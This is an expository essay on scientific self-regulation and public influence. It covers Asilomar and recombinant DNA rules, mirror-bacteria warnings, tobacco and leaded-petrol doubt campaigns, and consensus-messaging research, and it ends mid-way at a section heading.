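The international meeting took place from 24 to 27 February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. The organisers invited people chosen by the session chairmen, people doing or planning recombinant DNA research, and experts on its hazards. *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA*, by Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, lists 155 participants, of whom 83 came from American institutions, 51 from abroad and 21 from the news media. The journalists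 agreed to publish nothing until the meeting ended. Nobody represented laboratory technicians or people living near laboratories, and the French biologist Philippe Kourilsky later regretted the absence of ecologists.

The biologist David Baltimore, who opened the meeting, kept the technique's use in biological weapons and in altering human beings off the agenda. Critics have brought up this decision ever since. The organisers also asked speakers to say little about benefits. On the third day the participants received an open letter from Science for the People, a group of politically radical scientists. Its signatories, who included the Harvard bacterial geneticist Jonathan Beckwith, said molecular biologists could not regulate the field wisely by themselves, and wanted the pause to continue until the public had a say. The conference never formally discussed the letter.

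The participants were divided. When a panel proposed elaborate restrictions on work with bacteria, Anderson asked its members to raise their hands if they had handled organisms that cause epidemics, and they admitted they had little experience. James Watson, who had helped write the 1974 letter, now wanted to end the pause without such rules. Andrew Lewis, an NIH virologist, thought his colleagues on the virus panel were too lax and wrote a minority report. Joshua Lederberg, a Nobel prize-winning geneticist, feared that the recommendations would harden into legislation.

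On the third evening, lawyers told the scientists that the public would insist on a role and that a laboratory could be liable for injuries. Fredrickson writes that this made the scientists more determined to finish. The organisers worked through the night on a draft, and the next morning only four or five people, including Watson, Lederberg and Cohen, voted against it. The organisers later dropped one section because nobody had discussed it, and attached a model for monitoring compliance as an appendix. The scientists had debated the rules at length but hardly discussed who would enforce them.

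### Matching precautions to risk

Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975), in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, based the rules on matching containment to the estimated risk as closely as possible. Physical containment, such as filters and airlocks, keeps organisms inside the laboratory, while biological containment uses bacteria, plasmids and viruses unable to survive outside it. Biological containment gained much of its support at Asilomar, where Sydney Brenner, a Cambridge molecular biologist, led a session on it. That night several participants stayed up designing a safer virus for carrying genes.

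| Estimated risk | Main physical precautions | Bacteria and carriers | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Laboratory coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection | Ordinary strains | Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature |
| Low | No pipetting by mouth, access for staff only, safety cabinets for work that creates a fine spray | Ordinary strains until safer ones exist | Joining DNA from bacteria that do not normally exchange genes |
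| Moderate | Gloves, safety cabinets, air pressure below that outside | Strains that grow poorly outside the laboratory | Copying random fragments of mammal DNA |
| High | Airlocks, showers on leaving, treated air and waste | Strains that rigorous tests show to be confined to the laboratory | Adding antibiotic resistance to the most virulent human pathogens |

Scientists were to put off copying DNA from highly dangerous pathogens, copying toxin genes, and growing more than ten litres of bacteria that could make a harmful product. Berg and colleagues wrote that their estimates of the risks were partly intuitive, and they expected precautions to start strict and change as evidence came in. They also urged research on whether laboratory bacteria survive outside the lab, and noted that molecular biologists did not generally do such work.

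The day after the conference, NIH's new advisory committee adopted the provisional statement as interim rules for government-funded laboratories. Fredrickson issued full guidelines on 23 June 1976, after public hearings and several drafts, one of which critics attacked as weaker than the Asilomar statement. The guidelines set four levels of physical containment, P1 to P4, and three of biological containment, EK1 to EK3. EK1 meant K-12, a standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*. EK2 meant a strain disabled so thoroughly that no more than one cell in 100 million should survive in nature. EK3 required tests in animals and people as well.

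The two scales could partly replace each other. A researcher who wanted to copy random fragments of monkey or human DNA could use a P3 laboratory with an EK3 strain, or a P4 laboratory with an EK2 strain. Because the probabilities multiply, a weaker bacterium makes up for a leakier room. At first, though, NIH had not approved any disabled strain. Curtiss had expected to make one quickly, but he needed well over a year to produce a strain that died in bile salts and could not grow without unusual nutrients. NIH certified it at the end of 1976.

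The guidelines had one large gap. NIH could withdraw grants from a university that broke them, but it had no authority over a company that used its own money.

### Cambridge takes a vote

Harvard University planned a P3 laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and some of its own biologists objected. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, disliked Harvard and called hearings. The first took place on the day Fredrickson issued the guidelines. Vellucci warned that something might crawl out of the laboratory, "such as a Frankenstein", according to Cambridge Day (2026). Maxine Singer, an NIH biochemist who had helped organise Asilomar, testified, and both sides included Nobel prize-winners. When councillors asked whether the risk was zero, scientists answered with probabilities, which reassured few people.

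Robert Neer, a resident who later worked on the city's rules for companies, recalls that the voluntary pause made people suspicious because they assumed scientists would not have accepted limits on harmless work. At this point the scientists had created public alarm, whereas the St. Louis tooth survey had provided measurements to a public that was already alarmed.

The city halted the research for six months and appointed seven residents to a review board. They included a doctor, a clerk at a typewriter-ribbon company and a nun who worked as a nurse, and none had done biological research. They met twice a week for four months and heard both sides as a jury would. In their report, they argued that the search for knowledge does not justify exposing the public to a risk unless an informed public accepts it. But they agreed unanimously that the research could go ahead under the NIH guidelines,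 with some extra safeguards.

The council enacted these rules in 1977. Unlike the NIH guidelines, the ordinance covered research in the city regardless of who funded it, and a local committee enforced it. Eight other cities and two states, Maryland and New York, passed laws of their own. New York's law did not pass until 1978 because Governor Hugh Carey vetoed a bill in 1977.

### The bills that died in Congress

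In early 1977 a federal law looked likely. A committee of government agencies, chaired by Fredrickson, recommended a law extending the guidelines to industry. Senator Edward Kennedy proposed creating an independent national commission to license laboratories and letting states and cities set stricter rules. Representative Paul Rogers wanted to leave regulation to the health department and limit local rules.

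Biologists organised against the strongest proposals. The American Society for Microbiology coordinated much of the lobbying, and universities sent their own representatives. More than 130 participants in the 1977 conference on nucleic acids, the annual meeting where scientists had raised the alarm in 1973, signed an open letter warning that legislation would burden research to guard against hazards that now looked remote. Many said they preferred federal rules to a patchwork of local ones, but they opposed a new regulator with power over what scientists could study.

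Cohen and a colleague made a new argument, suggesting that researchers were only repeating what nature already did. They reported that *E. coli* cells could use EcoRI to cut and join foreign DNA internally. Senators heard about the result before it was published. Critics replied that Cohen had first treated the bacteria to make them absorb DNA, so he had shown that such joining was possible but not that it was common. Kennedy stopped supporting his own bill in the autumn of 1977. Other versions continued into 1978, but Congress never passed one.

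Scientists' lobbying was a *contributory* cause of the bills' failure. Legislators also disagreed about whether federal law should override local rules, the original fears were fading, and no accident had occurred. In the fallout and ozone disputes, scientists had to overcome opponents who wanted to be left alone. Here the law would have regulated scientists themselves, and they used their expert authority to oppose it.

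### The evidence for loosening the rules

In June 1977 about 50 specialists met in Falmouth, Massachusetts, and concluded that inserting foreign DNA could not turn *E. coli* K-12 into the cause of an epidemic. K-12 had lived in laboratories since the 1920s and had lost features that disease-causing strains need to settle in the gut. Anderson and a colleague had presented similar evidence at Asilomar, but Fredrickson says the debate there moved too fast for participants to absorb it.

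The specialists had only addressed whether the organism could cause an epidemic. An organism that could not might still harm the person who swallowed it, for example by producing a hormone in the gut, or pass its plasmid to a tougher strain. The historian Susan Wright showed in *Molecular Politics* (1994) that some participants at Falmouth raised such possibilities. The chairman's widely circulated summary stressed the agreement about epidemics, and officials and lobbyists treated it as a more general reassurance.

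Two other findings strengthened the case. In 1977 Richard Roberts and Philip Sharp, who had both been at Asilomar, discovered with their colleagues that non-coding stretches interrupt many animal genes. Bacteria cannot remove these stretches, so they could not make working proteins from most genes that researchers copied directly from animal DNA. NIH scientists also put the complete DNA of polyoma, a virus that readily infects mice, into *E. coli* and gave the bacteria to mice. No mice were infected by bacteria carrying a single copy of the viral DNA. Injecting DNA that contained two linked copies did infect some mice, but far less easily than the virus itself. The results reassured most biologists, but a few pointed out that the experiment had created a new, if inefficient, route of infection.

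NIH first made large cuts to the precautions at the end of 1978, before it published the polyoma results. It exempted many experiments, lowered the containment levels for others and gave more seats on its advisory committee to people from outside science. Further cuts followed until most work with K-12 needed only ordinary laboratory practice. NIH never abolished the guidelines and still requires strict containment for dangerous pathogens.

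### Did self-regulation displace the public?

Strong evidence supports the favourable account of Asilomar. Scientists found the possible hazard, made it public and delayed work that might have won them prizes. They adopted rules stricter than most of them later thought necessary, then loosened them as knowledge improved, as the Asilomar statement had recommended. By the test used in the earlier cases, scientists' influence on the 1976 guidelines was *decisive*. No disaster had created demand for containment rules in 1975, and voters and companies were not pressing for them because hardly anyone else knew of the possible hazard.

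Critics reply that the scientists also decided what counted as the problem. Sheldon Krimsky, who had sat on the Cambridge review board, argued in *Genetic Alchemy* (1982) that the organisers turned a wide social question into a technical one that their own profession could answer, leaving out who should control the technology and for what purposes. *CRISPR Democracy* (2015), by Jasanoff, Benjamin Hurlbut and Krishanu Saha, argues that Asilomar dealt mainly with accidents inside laboratories, so it gave little help when companies later wanted to release genetically modified crops into fields.

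Wright argued that commercial competition explains the loosening of the rules better than the laboratory evidence does. Stanford applied in 1974 for a patent on the method that Boyer and Cohen had developed, and Boyer co-founded Genentech, the first large genetic engineering company, in April 1976, two months before NIH issued its guidelines. By the end of the decade universities and companies were warning that strict rules would drive the industry abroad. Britain loosened its precautions at about the same time, even though trade unionists and public representatives had sat on its advisory group since 1976 and a 1978 regulation required researchers to notify the authorities of their work. That is compatible with Wright's view that commercial pressure drove the change in both countries, but it also fits the simpler explanation that regulators in both were looking at the same reassuring data.

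Cambridge provides better evidence because the public did decide there. Citizens with no experience of biological research reached nearly the same technical conclusion as NIH, so wider participation would probably not have changed the containment levels much. But they wrote a locally enforced law that also covered private laboratories outside NIH's authority. The law did not drive research away. Biogen opened a laboratory in the city in 1983, and Cambridge Day reports that 130 biotechnology companies now hold permits there. Sam Lipson, the city's director of environmental health, thinks the clear rules helped attract Biogen. Harvard and MIT must account for much of the industry's growth, but Cambridge is a counterexample to the biologists' warning that binding rules would cripple the field.

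Cambridge Day adds that no known public health crisis has resulted from the research anywhere. People who think the alarm was exaggerated often cite this, while people who admire Asilomar can credit the precautions. But laboratories did far more recombinant DNA work after 1978, with far weaker containment, and the feared epidemics still did not happen, so most of the experiments were probably safe all along. Scientists could not have known that in 1974, and Fredrickson argues that a fair judgment of the conference must leave out what happened later. The safety record also has no bearing on the critics' main complaint, which concerned who had the right to accept the risk.

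The fiftieth anniversary in 2025 revived the dispute. Cobb (2025), in *Money and murder*, notes that people often cite Asilomar as an example of scientists regulating themselves, and that its biosafety rules have influenced regulation worldwide. An essay republished by the Center for Genetics and Society, an American public-interest group, argues that scientific self-regulation may win public acquiescence for a while but has bred distrust in the long run. A new conference that February, the Spirit of Asilomar, was still in session when a group of campaigners and academics challenged its democratic legitimacy. Distrust of biologists has many causes, including the origin of COVID-19, so it is hard to say how much of it began at Asilomar. The essay's claim is more persuasive about Cambridge in 1976, where residents took the scientists' private arrangements as a reason for suspicion.

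### Mirror bacteria

In December 2024 another group of scientists warned about creating mirror bacteria, which no one could yet do. Many biological molecules can exist in two forms that mirror each other, like a left and a right hand. Living things build proteins almost entirely from left-handed amino acids, and DNA from right-handed sugars. Chemists can already make some of the reversed molecules, which are promising as drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. A mirror bacterium would be made entirely of reversed molecules.

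The danger comes from the same property. Immune systems, digestive enzymes and most antibiotics work by fitting the shapes of the molecules they meet, and would often fail to fit reversed ones. A mirror bacterium might therefore escape the immune defences of people, animals and plants, as well as the viruses and predators that normally keep bacteria in check. It could use fewer nutrients than ordinary bacteria, but the scientists concluded that a robust strain might still spread widely, as The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* explains. Their article in *Science* came with a 299-page technical report. They estimated that the ability to create mirror bacteria was at least a decade away, while Glickstein (2026), in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*, suggests ten to 30 years.

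According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), the 38 signatories included several who had once hoped to make mirror organisms themselves. Giving up that aim was a smaller sacrifice than the 1974 pause was for Berg's colleagues, who wanted to return to their experiments within months. Most accounts find few benefits in a whole mirror bacterium, and no industry depends on one. The signatories wanted research on mirror molecules, the useful part of the field, to continue, but that research may shorten the path to an organism. The World Health Organization's *Q&A on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) identifies mirror genomes and complete sets of mirror proteins as possible precursors. In March 2026 the United Nations' scientific advisory board concluded that the ability to develop mirror life was growing and noted that chemists had already built mirror enzymes (reported by BBC Science Focus).

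Other experts largely supported the warning. Germany's official biosafety committee examined the analysis in 2025 and agreed with its key findings. A statement signed at the Spirit of Asilomar conference opposed creating mirror life unless research convincingly showed that it would not pose severe risks. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a global moratorium, but that Britain's main research funder added the subject to its guidance on research that could be misused.

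The American government went further in July 2026 with the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), which ends federal funding for several categories of experiment. A footnote adds the creation of mirror organisms. Wain-Hobson (2026), in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, welcomes the footnote as what many signatories had in mind. The policy grew out of a long dispute over gain-of-function research, which can make pathogens more dangerous. The mirror scientists did not cause the policy, but their warning was decisive for the footnote, because without it officials would hardly have thought to prohibit an organism that does not exist.

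Officials scheduled the policy to take effect in mid-November 2026, according to Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026). Researchers who break it can lose their grants and become ineligible for new federal life-science funding for up to five years. Like the 1976 guidelines, the policy does not cover privately funded laboratories, which have no federal grants to lose. The administration wants Congress to pass a law covering privately funded research. No government had yet banned mirror life by statute, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese report on the policy, and scientists disagreed about whether one should.

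## How an industry creates doubt about a finding

Manufactured doubt is uncertainty that an interested party creates or exaggerates to delay regulation. Outsiders find it hard to recognise. In the 1970s the makers of CFCs said, correctly, that nobody had observed ozone loss, and an observer could not tell whether they wanted an answer or only wanted to delay regulation. Historians can say more about the tobacco industry, because lawsuits in the 1990s forced American cigarette companies to release their internal papers. The Industry Documents Library at the University of California, San Francisco, holds some 14 million documents from tobacco companies. Many record what executives and lawyers wrote to one another while the companies publicly called for more research.

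### The tobacco strategy

In December 1952 *Reader's Digest*, then the world's most widely circulated publication, ran an article called "Cancer by the Carton". The next year, researchers reported that mice developed cancers after being painted with cigarette tar. In December 1953 the heads of six American tobacco companies met and agreed on a response with the public relations firm Hill and Knowlton. Its founder, John Hill, persuaded them that supporting science would serve them better than shunning it, according to *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*. In 1954 they created the Tobacco Industry Research Committee and put a prominent geneticist, C. C. Little, in charge. They hired Robert Hockett as his deputy. Hockett had been the first scientific director of a research foundation that the sugar industry set up in 1943, according to *Sugar Industry Influence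 on the Scientific Agenda*.

Tobacco companies could create doubt about the harm of smoking without having to show that cigarettes were safe. In a 1969 advertising proposal, someone at Brown & Williamson, a large manufacturer, wrote that "Doubt is our product" because it was the best way to compete with what the public already knew about smoking and disease (quoted in SourceWatch's *Smoking and Health Proposal*). In 1972 Fred Panzer of the Tobacco Institute, the industry's lobby group, told its president that the industry had followed a "holding strategy" for nearly twenty years, which he described as "creating doubt about the health charge without actually denying it". By then the companies' own research had linked smoking to disease.

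The tobacco industry created doubt partly by paying for research on other causes of disease. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) takes an example from *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway's account of the campaign. The industry's research committee supported Wilhelm Hueper of the National Cancer Institute, whose research convincingly linked asbestos to lung cancer. His findings were correct, and the industry could use them without distorting them to draw attention away from cigarettes. *Tobacco industry manipulation of research* (Bero) describes how law firms representing the companies also chose and funded projects on genetics, stress and low-protein diets. Having lawyers in charge helped to keep unfavourable results out of court.

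The companies also recruited scientists with strong credentials. Frederick Seitz, a physicist and former president of the National Academy of Sciences, ran a medical research programme for the cigarette maker R. J. Reynolds from 1979. When evidence began to suggest that passive smoking (breathing other people's smoke) was harmful, the industry looked for experts abroad. According to the notes of a 1988 meeting in London, Philip Morris proposed teams of scientists in key countries, organised by a coordinating scientist and American lawyers, "to keep the controversy alive". The industry also sometimes hid its role in publications that supported its position. Davis (2008), in *British American Tobacco ghost-wrote reports on tobacco advertising bans*, found that the company had secretly written two reports that named a marketing professor as editor. The reports concluded that advertising bans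 did little to reduce smoking, and opponents of bans cited them to legislators.

The industry could keep calling for more proof indefinitely if it also influenced what counted as proof. In the 1990s Philip Morris promoted a code of good practice for epidemiology, the study of disease in populations. Under the version it favoured, regulators would have given little weight to any increase in risk smaller than a doubling. Passive smoking raises a non-smoker's risk of lung cancer by much less. A large European study from 1998, cited by Bero, put the increase at 16 per cent for people married to smokers. Regulators following the code would have given that finding little weight however many studies confirmed it.

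Finally, the industry asked journalists for balance. From 1949 to 1987 American broadcasters had to follow the federal Fairness Doctrine, which in practice meant giving opposing views on a controversial subject roughly equal time. Oreskes and Conway argue that the companies used it to get their side on the air. British newspapers had no such rule, but in June 1986 *The Times* ran the headline "passive smoking: no significant danger" over a report on a study of more than 12,000 people. Three days later a council funded by the tobacco industry was using the article. Peto and Doll (1986) pointed out in *Passive smoking* that the relevant data came from only 47 married non-smokers with lung cancer. The risk for non-smokers married to smokers was 1.1 times that of those married to non-smokers, but the plausible range ran from 0.5 to 2.4 times, so the study could neither show a danger nor rule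 one out.

### Who wrote the reassuring reviews?

Most doctors and officials never read the original studies on passive smoking. They read reviews, so review authors had a good deal of influence. In *Why Review Articles on the Health-Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions* (1998), Barnes and Bero collected 106 English-language reviews published between 1980 and 1995. Two trained assessors graded the quality of each review without knowing who wrote it or what hypothesis the study was testing. Barnes and Bero counted authors as affiliated with the industry if they were known to have taken its money or joined in activities it sponsored. The table gives the results, and the breakdown by affiliation comes from BMJ's *Links to Tobacco Industry Influences Review Conclusions* (1998).

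| Authors | Reviews | Concluded that passive smoking is not harmful | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affiliated with the tobacco industry | 31 | 29 | 94% |
| No known affiliation | 75 | 10 | 13% |
| All | 106 | 39 | 37% |

After allowing for an article's quality, topic, year and peer review, Barnes and Bero found that only affiliation with the industry predicted its conclusion, with an odds ratio of 88.4. BMJ reported this as "88 times more likely", a common mistake that treats a ratio of odds as a ratio of probabilities. Before any adjustment, 29 of the 31 affiliated reviews (94 per cent) found no harm, compared with 10 of the 75 others (13 per cent). The probabilities differ by a factor of seven, and the odds by a factor of about 94. The adjusted odds ratio is very uncertain, with a range from 16 to 477, because only two affiliated reviews went against the industry.

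The study does not show whether the money changed anyone's mind, since the industry may have sought out scientists who already doubted the danger. Whether it did matters for judging the scientists, but much less for the official who read the reviews. Three-quarters of the articles did not disclose who had paid for the work, so the official could not have known from those articles to take the funding into account.

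### How true results can mislead

The tobacco strategy might have made little difference, because smoking was part of everyday life, including for many doctors and legislators, and the companies gave politicians a lot of money. Weatherall and colleagues, philosophers of science, built a mathematical model to see what the strategy could achieve by itself.

Scientists in the model choose between a familiar option that succeeds 50 per cent of the time and a new one. They know the new option is either slightly better or slightly worse, and it is in fact better. For tobacco, the new option might represent restrictions on smoking. Each scientist who favours it tests it a fixed number of times per round, shares the result with colleagues, and updates their belief by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability from new evidence. Policymakers run no tests, start out sceptical, and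 learn from some of the scientists. A propagandist sees every result and passes on to the policymakers only those that make the new option look worse.

Suppose the new option succeeds 55 per cent of the time. A study of n trials (where n is even) points the wrong way if fewer than half of them succeed, and the probability of that is

P = Σ [n! / (i! (n − i)!)] × 0.55<sup>i</sup> × 0.45<sup>n−i</sup>, summed from i = 0 to n/2 − 1.

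In an honest study of ten trials, the chances of zero, one, two, three and four successes are 0.03, 0.42, 2.29, 7.46 and 15.96 per cent. These add up to 26.2 per cent, so about one such study in four points the wrong way. With 100 trials, the share falls to 13.5 per cent, or about one in seven.

The effect on a policymaker is easy to calculate. The new option's success rate must be either 55 or 45 per cent, so each success multiplies the odds that it is better by 11/9 and each failure divides them by 11/9. The total change in the odds therefore depends only on the number of successes minus the number of failures. The table assumes that 20 scientists test the new option in each round and that the policymaker hears directly from ten of them.

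| | Studies of 10 trials | Studies of 100 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Point the wrong way | 26.2% | 13.5% |
| Tie | 23.4% | 4.8% |
| Point the right way | 50.4% | 81.7% |
| Average score from the ten scientists | +10 | +100 |
| Average score from the propagandist's selection | −16 | −16 |

When studies are small, the propagandist finds about five each round that point the wrong way, with an average of 3.5 successes and 6.5 failures per study. The policymaker's net score is about −6 each round, which cuts their odds on the truth by roughly two-thirds. But the scientists, who see all the results, become almost certain that the new option is better. Nobody in this example has faked, hidden or botched a study. With 100 trials per study, the propagandist has nearly as much material to share, but the scientists' evidence far outweighs it.

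Policymakers do better if they listen to more scientists. In the example, a policymaker who hears from all 20 scientists has a net score of +4 and slowly learns the truth. But adding scientists can make things worse if the policymaker still listens to only ten, because 40 scientists would give the propagandist twice as many misleading results. Long debates can also help the propagandist by allowing more time for such results to appear.

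A propagandist can also run studies and publish only the convenient ones, and this works best when each study is as small as possible. One study of 1,000 trials would point the wrong way less than once in 1,000 attempts, but 1,000 studies of a single trial would produce about 450 failures that the propagandist could publish. But Weatherall and colleagues found that sharing other people's results was often more effective, and it is cheaper and harder to detect. When they replaced the propagandist in their model with a journalist who reported one study from each side every round, the policymakers still learned the truth, because the studies that favoured it were stronger on average, but much more slowly than if the journalist had reported everything.

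The model assumes that scientists are honest and equally competent, and that there are only two possible answers. Its policymakers count a study twice if they hear of it from both a scientist and the propagandist. When Weatherall and colleagues removed this double counting, the propagandist became weaker but the general pattern remained. They left out simulations in which the scientists themselves settled on the wrong answer. The most important assumption is that policymakers take the propagandist's evidence at face value. An official who knew somebody had filtered the results would discount them, which may be why the companies tried so hard to conceal their involvement.

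The model shows that selective sharing can mislead careful people, but it does not show that this is why governments acted slowly on smoking. It also helps explain why scientific assessments like the 1985 international review of ozone are valuable, since officials who receive a summary of all the studies are much harder to mislead with a few of them.

### Leaded petrol

An industry can also delay a rule by controlling who does the research. In 1921 General Motors researchers discovered that tetraethyl lead stopped car engines from knocking. Soon after production began, between 13 and 15 workers died and more than 300 became psychotic, according to *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe* (Needleman, 1998). The manufacturers suspended sales, and in May 1925 the Surgeon General, the government's chief public health officer, called a conference.

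Everyone at the conference agreed that the factories had to become safer. Public health experts also feared that exhaust fumes would poison people in the streets, but they had almost no data. Robert Kehoe, a young physician working for the industry, replied that the company would stop selling leaded petrol at once if anybody showed "an actual hazard", but that it should not abandon so useful a product because of opinions. DuPont, which also made tetraethyl lead, made much the same promise about CFCs half a century later. One doctor proposed the opposite burden of proof, that the company should withhold the product until someone had conclusively shown that it was not poisonous, but he persuaded few people.

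In January 1926 an expert committee found "no good grounds" for a ban, but it warned that years of wider use might cause chronic disease and asked the government to keep investigating. The Public Health Service instead took Kehoe's advice and left further studies to the industry. *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe's Paradigm of "Show Me the Data"* (Nriagu, 1998) describes how the lead industry built Kehoe a laboratory at the University of Cincinnati, financed most of his research and paid all but one dollar of his annual salary. For decades, anyone who asked for proof of harm had to rely mainly on data that Kehoe had collected.

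His studies had a basic flaw because he determined the normal level of lead from people who had been exposed to it. He first measured factory workers who did not handle tetraethyl lead but worked in the same contaminated plant. When critics objected, he tested villagers outside Mexico City, but they turned out to be eating from dishes that contained lead. He found lead in everyone he tested and concluded that it was a natural part of the human body. He also believed that the body got rid of as much lead as it took in, and that children were safe below a blood level more than 20 times the one at which American health authorities now recommend follow-up.

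The challenge came from Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology. While measuring lead isotopes to determine the age of the Earth, he found that stray lead was contaminating his samples. He built an ultra-clean laboratory to keep it out, and later measured lead in Greenland ice, deep-sea fish and ancient mummies. In 1965 he estimated that Americans carried about 100 times as much lead as people had before industry. Caltech's *Getting the Lead Out* quotes him as writing that the average resident was suffering "severe chronic lead insult". Kehoe reviewed the manuscript and recommended publishing it because he thought readers should see how wrong it was.

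Patterson could show that normal lead levels were not natural, but he could not show that they made people ill. At Senator Edmund Muskie's hearings in 1966, Kehoe said he had more experience in the field than anyone else alive, and Patterson attacked the Public Health Service for working with the industry. Patterson later told Needleman that the Service and the American Petroleum Institute had ended his research contracts after he refused to produce results that suited Ethyl, the company that sold the additive. In 1970 the government commissioned the National Academy of Sciences to review airborne lead. Kehoe became a consultant to the review, while its organisers passed over Patterson and three other experts who were worried about lead.

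Leaded petrol ended mainly because of catalytic converters, which had little to do with this argument. Manufacturers began fitting them to most new American cars in 1975 to reduce smog, and because lead ruins the converters, those cars needed unleaded fuel. The Environmental Protection Agency also ordered cuts in the lead content of other petrol, on health grounds. Ethyl sued, and in 1976 a federal appeals court ruled by five votes to four that the agency could act on a significant risk without proof of actual harm. The decision overturned the rule Kehoe had proposed in 1925.

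Evidence of harm then accumulated quickly. Herbert Needleman, a physician, measured lead in baby teeth, as the St. Louis researchers had measured strontium-90. He reported in 1979 that children with high levels scored about four points lower on IQ tests, though none had obvious lead poisoning. Government surveys found that Americans' average blood lead fell by more than a third between 1976 and 1980, in step with the amount of lead in petrol. In 1985 the agency cut the permitted lead in leaded petrol by about 90 per cent. Average blood lead in American children fell from 15 micrograms per 100 millilitres in 1978 to 3.6 by the late 1990s.

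Scientists' influence on the phase-out was *contributory*, because they sped up the end of leaded petrol, which would have largely disappeared anyway as older cars wore out. Kehoe's control over research had certainly helped to delay a rule before that, but so had the law. The Surgeon General told the 1925 conference that no federal statute let his service regulate the product, even if it proved harmful. Kehoe may also have believed everything he said. The industry did not need him to lie, because it had chosen an expert who was confident that lead was safe, and few others had the money to check.

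### Is every doubter a merchant of doubt?

Besides describing the tobacco industry's tactics, Oreskes and Conway traced a few prominent physicists, among them Seitz and Fred Singer, through later disputes over acid rain, the ozone layer, passive smoking and climate change. They argued that these men, who had built their careers during the Cold War, opposed regulation mainly as a threat to free markets. People who question the evidence behind a regulation are now often called "merchants of doubt", after the book's title, and the label can be unfair.

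Some of the industry's criticisms were correct. Bero, who writes mostly about the industry's misconduct, reports that the Environmental Protection Agency revised and improved its 1992 assessment of passive smoking in response to them. The number of comments the industry submitted probably also delayed the report. Bero also found that industry-funded studies do not consistently use worse methods than other studies. Bias often enters through the choice of question or the decision to publish.

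Independent scientists had doubts about passive smoking too, as the ten reassuring reviews by authors with no known industry ties suggest. *Defending legitimate epidemiologic research* reports that John Bailar, a respected epidemiologist, wrote in 1999 that nobody yet knew accurately whether passive smoking increased the risk of heart disease. That article is a researcher's defence of his own work, so its selection of quotations favours his side. Another researcher, writing in Quillette's *Dogmatism, Data, and Public Health* (2023), recalls finding no clear link with lung cancer in his early data. He says he drew no conclusion because he had few cases, and then watched others treat weak studies as further proof of harm.

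The statistician Peter Lee is harder to judge. He was an author of the study that *The Times* misreported in 1986, and he replied in a letter also called *Passive smoking* (1986) that he had concluded from all the available evidence that any effect was small and might not exist. His group had pooled the published studies and found an increase in lung cancer risk of about 30 per cent, but he thought bias might explain it. *Prof. Peto and Sir Richard Doll reply* (1986) answered that bias could work in either direction, and that Lee's group had mentioned only kinds that would exaggerate the danger. Peto and Doll also admitted that nobody could estimate the number of deaths precisely. Lee was a consultant to the tobacco industry, and *Environmental Tobacco Smoke and Mortality* (Law, 1993) criticised him for not saying so in a later book.

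Lee's consultancy gave readers a reason to check his argument, but Peto and Doll's reply about bias would have been just as strong if he had taken no money. Barnes and Bero's results support using affiliation as a warning, especially for officials who cannot judge the statistics themselves, but they do not show that any particular affiliated author was wrong. In the selective-sharing model, the person who selects the results is responsible for the deception, not the scientist whose study happened to support the wrong conclusion.

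Critics who want an answer usually apply the same standard to reassuring studies as to alarming ones, and can say what result would change their minds. The tobacco companies' own memos show that they failed this test. Panzer described two decades of deliberate delay, and in 2006 a federal judge in Washington ruled that the companies had conspired for decades to deceive the public. Most accusations of this kind are not backed by such internal documents, and calling an honest critic a merchant of doubt can keep useful corrections out of the debate.

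The research on passive smoking is still open to criticism. *Health effects associated with exposure to secondhand smoke*, a recent analysis that deliberately uses conservative estimates, found that the studies were highly inconsistent. It still concluded that second-hand smoke is harmful and supported smoke-free policies.

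## What expert agreement and dissent do to public opinion

The tobacco companies assumed that people who think the experts disagree will not demand regulation. In 2002 the American political strategist Frank Luntz applied the same idea to global warming, advising that scientific uncertainty be kept at the centre of the debate because voters would change their views once they thought the science was settled. Psychologists and economists have since tested the assumption by telling people how far scientists agree and then asking what they believe and what they want done. Most of the participants are American, and most of the experiments concern climate change, where about 97 per cent of climate scientists agree that human activity is warming the planet.

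### The gateway belief model

Perceived consensus is how much agreement among experts a person believes there is, and it can be far below the real figure. In a 2014 survey, only 12 per cent of Americans thought that at least 90 per cent of climate scientists agreed about human-caused climate change. In *The Scientific Consensus on Climate Change as a Gateway Belief*, van der Linden, Leiserowitz and colleagues (2015) proposed that telling people about expert agreement raises perceived consensus, which makes them more likely to believe that climate change is happening and that humans cause it, and more worried about it. These changes would then increase their support for action.

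The reasoning behind this "gateway belief model" is that few people can check the evidence themselves, so they use agreement among experts as a shortcut. It may also be easier to change what people think scientists believe than to change opinions tied to their politics. But the message doesn't mention any policy, so its effect should weaken with each step.

To test the model, van der Linden and colleagues asked 1,104 Americans to estimate the scientific consensus at the beginning and end of a survey. In between, most of them saw a version of the 97 per cent message, such as a sentence, a pie chart or a metaphor. Their estimates rose by 12.8 points more than those of a control group. The researchers then calculated how changes in one answer went with changes in the next, with every answer on a scale from 0 to 100. For example, when a person's estimate of the consensus rose by one point, their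 belief that humans cause climate change rose by 0.15 points. Multiplying the figures along each route through the model gives the effect of one extra point of perceived consensus on support for action.

| Route to support for action | Calculation | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that climate change is happening | 0.12 × 0.08 | 0.0096 |
| The same belief, then worry | 0.12 × 0.07 × 0.19 | 0.0016 |
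| Belief that humans cause it | 0.15 × 0.08 | 0.0120 |
| The same belief, then worry | 0.15 × 0.13 × 0.19 | 0.0037 |
| Worry alone | 0.07 × 0.19 | 0.0133 |
| All routes | | 0.0402 |

Raising perceived consensus by 12.8 points should raise support for action by 12.8 × 0.0402, or about half a point out of 100. Dan Kahan, a Yale professor who studies how people's values affect their view of science, questioned whether the effect on support had any practical importance.

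### How much does the message change?

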